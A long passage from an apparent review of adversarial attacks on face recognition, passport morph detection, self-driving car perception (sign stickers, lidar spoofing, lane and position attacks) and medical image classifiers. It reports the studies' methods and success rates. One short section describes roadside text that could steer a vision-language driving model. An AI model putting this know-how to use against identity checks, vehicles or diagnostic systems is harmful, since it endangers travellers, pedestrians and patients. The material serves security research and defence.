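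The table shows how many people the software identified correctly in each disguise, using the setting that worked best for that disguise. The snoods were tubes of thin printed fabric worn over the face.

| Disguise | 22 white participants, 2023 → 2024 | 9 Indian participants, 2023 → 2024 | 8 Nigerian participants, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |
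| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Safety goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Hat that floods the face with light | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |

The snood with lines was the most effective disguise in 2023, but a year later it failed against the software most of the time. The lit hat still worked for more than half of the white participants but for hardly anyone else. Each person in the smallest group accounts for about 12 percentage points of its result, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The figures also overstate the software's performance, because an operator has to choose one setting for everybody.

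However, the team used only free, open-source models, to keep the volunteers' faces off other companies' servers, and they expect commercial systems to do better. In an earlier test with 14 people, recognition was also much worse in a corridor with uneven light and in a hall with a camera high in one corner. If someone wearing special clothing goes unrecognized in such a hall, the reason may be the camera's position rather than the clothing.

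In Petrelli and colleagues' early trials, masks that covered only the nose and mouth failed to fool face recognition, as did most make-up. They note that this contradicts the published successes, but the disguises in their trials did not use computed patterns. They suggest that the successes depend on the computed perturbation rather than the object that carries it, which fits the difference in results between random and computed make-up. None of these studies retested the computed patterns on later models.

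A person who evades surveillance on the day may still be identified later. An operator who keeps the recording can search it again with better software, as Petrelli and colleagues did with theirs.

### Wearing somebody else's face

Impersonating someone with a printed or moulded copy of their face is simpler than using a computed pattern. Retail Customer Experience's *Researchers* (2019) reports a claim by the AI company Kneron that a lifelike printed mask had fooled Alipay and WeChat payment tablets, a Chinese border checkpoint and a passport gate at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Kneron also said that the mask had failed against some software. These are a vendor's claims about its own tests, and they include no success rates.

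Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, studied a cheaper kind of mask, a photograph of a face printed on stretchy nylon. The team, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and two Indian institutions, bought 28 of these masks from an online seller. They filmed 25 volunteers and three mannequins wearing them, on the front and the back of the head, and collected 51,218 attack images. For comparison, they took 3,760 images of 100 people's real faces. They used one model of phone for all the images.

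They then tested five published liveness detectors, none of which had trained on nylon masks. The table shows how many real faces each detector rejects when its threshold lets through 5% of the masks worn on the front of the head.

| Liveness detector | Real faces rejected, masks on people | Real faces rejected, masks on mannequins |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.94% | 29.49% |
| DGUA | 3.41% | 3.84% |
| FLIP | 10.41% | 41.68% |
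| LMFD | 16.52% | 16.12% |
| GACD | 32.62% | 32.45% |

Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, each trained on a different combination of public datasets. For CF on mannequins, the standard deviation is 40.70 points, which is larger than the average. This would happen if one version rejected around nine in ten real faces and the other three rejected fewer than one in ten. The choice of training data can therefore affect the results as much as the choice of method.

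The better results are also optimistic, because setting a threshold that lets through exactly 5% of the masks requires images of the masks, which an operator who has never seen a nylon mask won't have. Manasa and colleagues call the masks a significant threat, but they tested only liveness detection, not whether a matcher would take the wearer for the person in the photograph. A mask that passes as living skin but stretches the victim's features too far would still fail at a gate.

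### Two people, one passport

A morph is a single photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. If a morph is used in a passport, each of those people can travel on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border guard will see that the traveller resembles the picture, and that face recognition software will compute a high enough score to let any of them through. The passport is genuine, so inspecting the paper or the chip does not reveal the morph.

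A morph can match more than one person because the threshold has to be low enough to allow for ageing and poor light. Suppose that two strangers' embeddings are at right angles and that the morph's embedding lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, with a cosine of 0.71. A traveller who would score 0.7 against an ordinary photograph of themselves would score about 0.5 against the morph, still above the invented threshold of 0.4. A blend of three people would lower the score to about 0.4. Blending photographs does not average their embeddings exactly, so these figures are only illustrative.

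Leading developers' face matchers have missed far fewer genuine matches over the past seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs has hardly improved, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. One likely reason is that a matcher that recognises people despite larger differences between photographs will also recognise them in a blend. Mei Ngan of NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart may also solve this problem, but NIST slides from 2025 show two commercial matchers still confusing twins, and also a pair of sisters, at a threshold that would wrongly match fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers.

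Agencies can also run a separate morph detector. One type examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or marks around the iris and nostrils. The other type compares the photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method but did far worse on pictures that had been printed and scanned. This matters because many countries receive passport photographs by post and scan them.

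NIST reported that by August 2025 the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate, if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could drop to well below 40%. These detectors learn the marks of particular tools, as liveness detectors trained on known fakes do. The best two-image detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs, because they compare identities and depend less on such marks.

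A passport office can also compare a submitted photograph with those in its files and look for strong matches with more than one person. In 2022 NIST found that the best version of this method caught 92% of morphs when both people were on file and 77% when only the applicant was, again with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. Suppose an airport's gates handle 10,000 travellers a day and one of them has a morphed passport. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would stop about 100 honest travellers a day and still miss the morph more than a quarter of the time. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency adding a morph detector might keep queues short by making the face matcher slightly less strict, at the risk of letting through more ordinary impostors. For now, Ngan proposes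 running the detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

The most reliable remedy is for officials to take the photograph themselves, so that applicants cannot submit an altered one. A bank or shop that checks customers over the internet cannot do this.

### When the attacker owns the camera

At an airport, an impostor has to present something to the operator's camera. In a remote check, the customer's own phone takes the pictures, so an attacker can replace the camera's output with a prepared video, which is called an injection attack. Printing, lighting and viewing angle don't degrade the video, and the attacker can rehearse in private.

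An injected video also avoids much of what face liveness detectors are designed to detect. Paper, screens and masks leave traces when a camera photographs them, such as a missing pulse in the skin or the wrong reflections. An injected video does not have to be filmed by a camera, so many of these traces are absent. Platforms therefore ask the customer to nod, blink or turn their head, because they assume a stolen photograph cannot.

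A court case in the Chinese city of Hangzhou undermines that assumption. *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026) reported in October 2026 that two men had used photographs gathered online to make AI videos of people nodding, shaking their heads and blinking, and had used the videos to get past a shopping platform's face check. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), a China National Radio report, gives the fullest account. The men, whom the court named only as Zhang and Wang, had obtained phone numbers, profile pictures and identity details through a foreign social media app. They put face-swapped videos into the phone's camera feed with a virtual camera, a program that stands in for the real camera. They then sold the account holders' delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents, and charged other people for false identity verification.

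The defendants entered nearly 30 accounts, according to *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), a commentary in China's Legal Daily (法治日报). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan in public-interest damages. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts, but the case proves that the method worked repeatedly on a commercial platform, which few experiments on perturbations can do. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 806* records a separate police investigation in Hangzhou, with four arrests, of a group that turned still pictures into videos to pass face checks.

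Zhang Xiaohan, a Fudan University researcher interviewed by 马 and colleagues, gives two reasons why platforms struggle to stop such attacks. Platforms cannot be sure that video from a cheap or modified phone came from its camera, and running an elaborate check on every login may cost them too much. An employee of a large bank told 马 and colleagues that its system also examines image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth. If so, the Hangzhou method might not work there, but the bank's account would need independent testing. The test would have to bypass the camera and feed in false video, as the laboratory BixeLab does, because holding masks up to the lens would not reveal this weakness.

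### Imitation and perturbation

Both the Hangzhou videos and Sharif's eyeglass frames are evasion attacks, but they exploit different weaknesses. The pattern on the frames is a perturbation computed from a model's gradient. People still recognize the wearer, but the software identifies the wearer as somebody else. The forger of a generated video needs no information about the detector and tries only to make a good likeness, which may also fool people.

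A perturbation that fools one system may not work on another, but a good likeness should match on any system that recognises the victim, and a more accurate matcher may accept it more readily. The liveness detector has to stop it, and if the detector checks for nodding and blinking, the generated video shows those movements. The two attacks therefore need different defences, since training a matcher to ignore small perturbations would not have protected the account holders in Hangzhou, and checking that the video really came from the phone's camera would not stop an attacker wearing patterned glasses.

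## Cars that read signs, lanes and obstacles

Unlike a passport gate, which checks each traveller once, a car's software checks everything around it many times a second and combines the results before it brakes or steers. A crafted input that fools a detector in one image may therefore not change what the car does.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Self-driving cars commonly use three kinds of sensor to observe the road. Cameras record the colours and shapes that a car needs to recognise signs and lane markings. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of the points the pulses hit.

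In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on vehicle sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how a car's software processes sensor data. Detectors find the objects in each frame, which may be a camera image or a lidar scan. A tracker links the detections from successive frames into moving objects, and a prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planner then chooses an action, and a controller turns it into braking, accelerating or steering. Another part of the software works out where the car is.

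Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which corrects a forecast a little with each new measurement. For an object that stays at a constant distance, a simplified version is

$$\hat d_t=\hat d_{t-1}+K\,(z_t-\hat d_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat d_t$ is the estimated distance at frame $t$, $z_t$ is the new measurement, and $K$ sets the weight given to that measurement. Suppose a car is following another at 30 metres and $K$ is 0.2. If an attack changes the measurement to 20 metres for one frame, the estimate falls to 28 metres, and the next correct measurement raises it to 28.4 metres. If the false measurement lasts ten frames, the estimate falls to about 21 metres, and the car may brake.

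Trackers also tolerate a few missed detections, so an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to do it in many consecutive frames. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement continuity. It is hard to meet on a road, where the distance and angle keep changing.

The later stages can also make an error worse. In tracker hijacking, a few frames of consistent displacement are enough to put the tracker on a false path. It is difficult to create a false car less than 5 metres in front of a modern lidar, but one further away that seems to be moving into the lane may also cause hard braking, because the prediction module expects a collision.

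Using several sensors also makes the attacker's task harder. A pedestrian missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. Some researchers have designed objects that fool both sensors at once, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combined sensors. Most published success rates therefore apply to one sensor and one model.

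### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known experiment on road signs, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to try to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit. They had built the classifier themselves rather than using any car's own software. It was a small network that recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and they computed the stickers with full knowledge of it.

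In the stationary test, the attack worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away, though some of the margins were narrow. At 5 feet and a slight angle, the classifier's confidence was 0.39 for the speed limit sign and 0.30 for the stop sign. The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

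Before each classification, though, the researchers cropped the image by hand so that the sign filled it. With rougher crops, the classifier was wrong about 90% of the time and chose the speed limit about 70% of the time. A car has to find the sign without this help. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from the sticker team and reached the conclusion stated in its title. But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack also fooled object detectors.

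An attacker can also make a car detect a sign where there is none. A detector may pick out a round company logo because it looks like a traffic sign. This is normally harmless because the classifier gives the logo a low confidence and a label that changes from frame to frame, so the software can discard the detection. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) computed designs that the classifier would consistently give the same false label with high confidence. When they drove towards the printed designs at about 10 mph, their own recognition system gave the intended label in 95.24% of the frames where it detected a custom-made sign, and in 56.60% of those where it detected an altered logo.

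*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes the first test on a production car. The researchers worked for the automotive supplier Harman and had no access to the car's model. They used their own classifiers to compute about 1,500 altered speed signs, showed them on a television to a camera connected to a different classifier, and kept the hundred or so that fooled that classifier most reliably. From these they chose a smaller set to print.

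On a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as successful if the car read the false speed or if its sign recognition froze, which sometimes lasted about a minute. Before the experiment, Morgulis and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so it does not show how often an unscreened sign would succeed. The result still shows that the car was vulnerable, because an attacker can screen signs too and needs only one that works.

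### Four recent cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure these attacks on commercial systems on a large scale. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and kept each brand's results anonymous. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that did both, so there were five functions to attack.

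The team rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign with stickers, and computed each on two surrogate models. They tested 30 combinations, three times each. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The last column of the table gives the result of a separate test, described below.

| Function | Attacks that worked | Sign still registered a minute after removal |
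|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two attacks that worked on Car 2 did so in all three runs. The other 28 combinations of attack and car never worked. Over all 90 runs the success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' own transfer tests. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would succeed. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time.

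Three runs are too few to establish the success rate for any single combination. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and three failures with a rate as high as 71%. Wang and colleagues also had to reconstruct the attacks because the original code was not available. But an attack that worked on most cars would be very unlikely to fail in 28 of 30 combinations.

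### How memory changes the odds

This may be partly because most of these cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position. This design makes sense for speed limits, which apply only from the sign onwards.

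A sticker that hides a sign from a car that reads signs has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. If the car checks $n$ independent frames and one detection is enough, a sticker that works with probability $p$ per frame keeps the sign hidden with probability $p^n$. A fake sign that works with probability $q$ per frame is detected with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for repeated tries at a fingerprint reader.

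A sticker that hides a sign in 90% of frames is far less effective against a car than a fake sign that registers in 10% of them, even though the sticker scores nine times higher in a frame-by-frame test. Over 30 frames, the sticker has only a 4% chance of hiding the sign in every frame, while the fake sign has a 96% chance of registering in at least one.

But successive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same view in the same light. The table shows the effect if the 30 frames fall into groups whose frames all give the same result.

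| How the 30 frames behave | Real sign stays hidden, at 90% per frame | Fake sign registers, at 10% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4% | 96% |
| 10 independent groups of 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 independent groups of 6 | 59% | 41% |
| All the same | 90% | 10% |

Correlation therefore makes it easier for an attacker to hide a sign and harder to fake one. Requiring several detections in a row before the car stores a sign would have a similar effect.

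Wang and colleagues allow for some of this by counting stretches of road instead of frames. Each stretch is the distance the car covers in the minimum time $t$ it needs to store a sign. At speed $v$, the car has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to store a sign visible over a distance $d$. If every stretch has the same success rate, $m$ replaces $n$ in the formulas. A faster car has fewer chances, so the sticker is more likely to work.

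Success rates also vary with distance, so an average can hide a stretch of road where the attack rarely works. In a test on a model the attackers knew fully, the method from the stop-sign study hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost every time beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach therefore cannot exceed 10%, however strongly the frames are correlated. After allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues put it at 6.6%.

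Another attack had two versions, a hiding sticker and a fake sign. From tests on publicly available models, the researchers estimated that the sticker would succeed 12.4% of the time and the fake sign 64.2% against models the attack had not been computed on. They did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the apparent advantage of fake signs still needs to be tested on the road.

Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks in the car park. Car 1 did not store signs and still resisted all six attacks. Car 2 did store them, but two attacks hid the stop sign from it throughout the approach. The low speed may have contributed to the failures, because a sticker had to work for much longer in the car park than it would on a street. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph.

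A person was driving in all these sign experiments. The experiments show that stickers can change what a car displays, but no car drove through a junction because of a sticker.

### False laser echoes

A lidar calculates the distance to an object from the time its laser pulse takes to return. If the echo arrives after time $t$, the distance is $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so delaying an echo by 100 nanoseconds makes the object seem 15 metres further away. In lidar spoofing, an attacker shines a laser at the sensor to replace real echoes with false ones. This can create a false object or hide a real one. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding an object as more dangerous, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

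Spoofing a sensor changes its measurements, but the attacker still has to make the detector respond to them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes attempts to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect nonexistent obstacles by sending the lidar false pulses that were not tailored to the detector. The false points covered only about 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, and the detector never took them for an object.

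Lidars have since become harder to spoof in some respects. To make a false object appear at a chosen place, an attacker must know where the lidar is scanning at each instant, and many newer models vary their timing at random. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks that an echo has the same pattern as the pulse the lidar sent. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. An attacker who only wants to hide an object does not need precise timing and can flood the sensor with pulses that drown out the real echoes.

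In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing at road speeds. Earlier experiments had used targets at most 15 metres away that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. The team placed its new equipment beside a private road and aimed it at an approaching car from 110 metres away, to try to hide a pedestrian standing next to the lane. A person drove the car four times at each speed while the team ran a detector on the lidar data and recorded the detector's output.

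The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two lidars, each with its own detector. The AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, so the team attacked it with a more elaborate method.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack success | Livox Horizon, pedestrian detected without attack | Hesai AT128, attack success | Hesai AT128, pedestrian detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
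| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the Livox lidar was effective down to 20 metres, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h. That distance excludes reaction time. If the pedestrian appears in the data at 20 metres and the software takes half a second to respond, the car travels 8 metres before braking. The results for the AT128 are clear only at long range. Closer than 40 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the success rates there are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

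A car at 60 km/h takes 0.6 seconds to go from 30 to 20 metres away from the pedestrian, enough time for six scans by a lidar that makes ten a second. If the attack has a 96% chance of hiding the pedestrian in each scan, and the scans are independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden in all six 78% of the time. A tracker might ignore a single detection among the six, so the chance that the car fails to react could be higher.

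Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the dummy at about 5 km/h. In another test, the attackers created a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

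Sato and colleagues describe these as the first spoofing attacks on a vehicle controlled by driving software, and they are the strongest evidence that an attack can affect a vehicle's braking. However, the high-speed tests and the automated driving tests were separate experiments with different lidars. The Autoware vehicle also found obstacles by grouping nearby points, a simpler method than the trained detectors used in the high-speed tests. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, but they acknowledge that their equipment is costly, that they tested it only on a flat, straight road, and that commercial robotaxis may have defences.

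Some attacks on lidar don't require the attacker to use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, which made objects appear or vanish in the data. The mirrors disrupted Autoware's obstacle detection and led to hazardous driving decisions. The researchers also used a simulator to repeat the attacks safely in different arrangements. Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment, in which objects placed around a parked car made driving software predict that the car would move, so the software braked hard to let it pass.

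Radar is vulnerable to similar attacks. False signals can make it detect objects that aren't there, and strong signals can mask real echoes, though both attacks weaken with distance. They also matter for cars with a human driver, because many automatic emergency braking systems depend on radar.

### Lanes and position

Lane-keeping software estimates where the lane lines are, and the controller continually steers towards the middle. A single detection doesn't decide the outcome, as it can with a stored stop sign, but a small error that persists can be enough to take the car out of its lane. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 100 km/h in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide. If a false line turns it one degree off course, it drifts sideways by about half a metre a second and begins to cross the real line in just under two seconds.

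In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined the lane detection of a Tesla. According to a summary by Morgulis and colleagues, the car could fail to detect a heavily blurred lane line, and certain stickers on the road could make it detect a false lane. The stickers had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions. Zhang and colleagues list later attacks that use a patch on the road and could send a car off the road if the false lane persists. They also describe how a single flashlight or patch at the roadside can corrupt the map that some cars build as they drive.

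An attacker can also push a car out of its lane by corrupting its estimate of its position. Some vehicles find their position by matching each lidar scan against a map or earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes how an attacker at the roadside could inject false points where this matching is weakest. The attack assumes a vehicle on a known route, such as a driverless bus, that relies on lidar alone for its position. Self-driving cars generally combine lidar with satellite positioning and other sensors, so the result does not apply directly to them.

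This kind of attack had often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because enough true points remained to correct the position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made it more effective there by moving the false points from scan to scan, so that they looked consistent with a moving vehicle. They also developed a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle. The system can reject a sideways movement that the lidar data imply but the inertial sensors did not record.

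### Driving with a vision-language model

Some newer driving systems replace part or all of this chain with a vision-language model, which turns camera images into a scene description, a plan or a steering command. Zhang and colleagues exclude such designs from their review, and their reasoning about trackers and stored signs may not apply to them. If a model judges each image separately, nothing corrects a wrong answer unless the designer gives the model earlier frames or keeps a conventional tracker alongside it.

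Attackers could also use text in the scene. The classifier in the stop-sign experiment could give only 17 possible answers, whatever was written on a nearby board. A vision-language model can read the board, and if it does not distinguish a road authority's sign from a stranger's poster, it might treat "all traffic turn left" as an instruction. The attacker would not need a gradient or a surrogate model, and large printed letters stay legible at distances where a finely detailed adversarial pattern blurs.

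Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made commercial models misdescribe pictures by altering image files, with no camera or vehicle involved, so their results do not show that such an attack would make a car manoeuvre wrongly. A convincing test of a driving model would have to place the text or pattern beside a track, let the model control the vehicle as it approached, and record whether the car turned or braked.

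## Medical images and diagnosis

A medical detector usually receives an image file that someone else has produced, unlike a car, which takes pictures with its own cameras. The file may come from someone who wants a particular result, such as a doctor who is paid for each operation or a company testing a drug.

### Who would gain

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, begin with the amount of money in American health care. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. American dermatologists typically earn more when they perform more procedures, and one in Florida was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

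An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by requiring a detector to confirm from a photograph that a mole needs removing. A dishonest dermatologist would then have a reason to perturb the photographs. A drug company would have a similar reason to perturb scans if regulators let software measure whether tumours had shrunk in a trial. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever a detector found diabetic damage, it too could perturb the images of mild cases so that the detector found none.

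*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder form of this behaviour that already exists in medical billing. American doctors describe each visit with standard codes, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to flag suspicious claims. Some doctors commit fraud by billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others shape the input without lying, by choosing the accurate codes that are more likely to get past the insurer's checks. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as hypertension.

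The other motive is sabotage. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, imagine an attacker who adds a tumour to a political candidate's scan, hides a patient's cancer to kill them, or alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which. Samuel Finlayson, in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), considers attacks meant to hurt patients unlikely, because ways of hacking pacemakers had been known for more than a decade and few people seemed to want to use them.

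### Why not change the record instead?

One objection is that someone who can alter a scan can often alter the record itself. An intruder in a hospital's network might rewrite the diagnosis or swap in another patient's scan without computing a gradient. Casula and colleagues made a similar point about fingerprint readers, where anyone who controls the link behind the sensor can send a stolen image.

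The objection is weakest when the person submitting the image commits the fraud. A dermatologist controls the photographs but not the insurer's decision. Sending a picture of someone else's mole would be simpler than computing a perturbation, but Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same image in other claims. Perturbing the patient's own image preserves its identifying features. *Jekyll* (2021), which describes a method for adding disease to a victim's own X-ray, gives the same reason for not substituting another patient's.

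Finlayson also expects that many doctors who would never submit a fake image would be comfortable rotating a genuine one or choosing the most favourable of several. If so, the most likely attack on an insurer's detector is a crude one that the attacker can plausibly deny.

The objection is stronger when the attacker is an intruder. Altering the scan has one advantage over altering the report, because the radiologist writes the false report in good faith and a colleague who reopens the scan will agree with it. But the alteration has to deceive a person, and a perturbation too faint to see leaves the tumour visible.

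### Three detectors and a set of pathology slides

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether medical detectors are vulnerable by building three, each modelled on a well-known published system. One detected diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from a version of ResNet-50 already trained on everyday pictures. The team attacked them with projected gradient descent, which produced changes people could not see, and with visible adversarial patches. For the black-box attacks, they computed the changes on a separately trained network of the same design. The table shows the share of images each detector classified correctly.

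| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The patches cut from real images serve as a control. The team took them from the images that the detector most confidently classified as the desired answer. These patches did far less damage than the computed ones, so covering part of the image explains little of the effect. On skin photographs, the computed patches also transferred better than the invisible perturbations.

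The black-box figures overstate what an attacker with less information could achieve, because the attacker in these tests knew the target's design and trained the surrogate for the same task. Finlayson and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic in medicine, where many developers start from the same few networks and publish their designs to win approval.

Models that classify microscope images of tissue are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* reports an attack that cut a model's accuracy in classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant from 98.90% to 10.99%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and the model did worse than that because the attack reversed most of its diagnoses.

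### Are medical models easier to fool?

Finlayson and colleagues list several features of medicine that help an attacker. Technicians take medical images in standard positions with standard exposure, so a perturbation does not have to survive the changes of angle and light that weaken a sticker on a road sign. Medical systems use a small number of network designs, so an attacker can easily find a good surrogate. Specialists often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases can expect a human reviewer to find the wrong answer plausible. Hospitals also replace software slowly, which leaves a known weakness open for years.

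Apart from these reasons why an attack might be easier to carry out, the models themselves might be more sensitive. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained detectors for the same three tasks and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. The three strongest attacks cut accuracy below 1% on all three tasks by changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. For everyday photographs, they cite an earlier result in which attacks generally needed more than eight levels.

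The comparison is unfair because the eight-level figure is for attacks that had to produce one chosen wrong answer out of many, while the medical attacks only had to swap one answer for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had already altered GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a one-level change. Medical models may well be more sensitive, but comparing one level with eight exaggerates the difference.

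Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why medical-image networks are more sensitive to attack. The first is that some medical images are full of fine biological texture, and the network responds to a larger part of the picture than the disease occupies. The second, to which they give more weight, is the size of the networks, which engineers designed to tell a thousand kinds of everyday object apart and which may be needlessly complex for finding one disease. Around the sample medical images they examined, the loss rose much more steeply than around everyday ones. This fits the second explanation, but comparing large and small networks trained on the same scans would test it better.

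### Are the altered images easier to detect?

The same study found that altered medical images were also easier to detect than altered everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell altered images from unaltered ones using the numbers in a late layer of the diagnostic network. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen altered image as more likely to be altered than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC was above 98% for every attack on every task, whereas leading detectors of altered everyday photographs often scored below 80% against some attacks. A classifier trained on only one attack also detected the other three.

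They explain this by how the perturbation shifts the network's attention, meaning the regions that most influence its answer. In a picture of a cat, the attack moved attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In a medical image, it moved attention from the diseased spot to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The disturbance stands out because a network normally responds to a medical image in a simple and localised way.

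None of these attacks was designed to avoid the second classifier. An attacker who knows about it can add its score to the quantity the search reduces, just as Biggio and colleagues added a term that kept their PDF files close to harmless ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed at the diseased region might produce features that look normal. Their result therefore shows that standard attacks leave an obvious trace in medical networks, but it is little evidence that the classifier would catch an attacker who tries to hide that trace. The skin test also used only 107 images.

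### Tumours that radiologists believe

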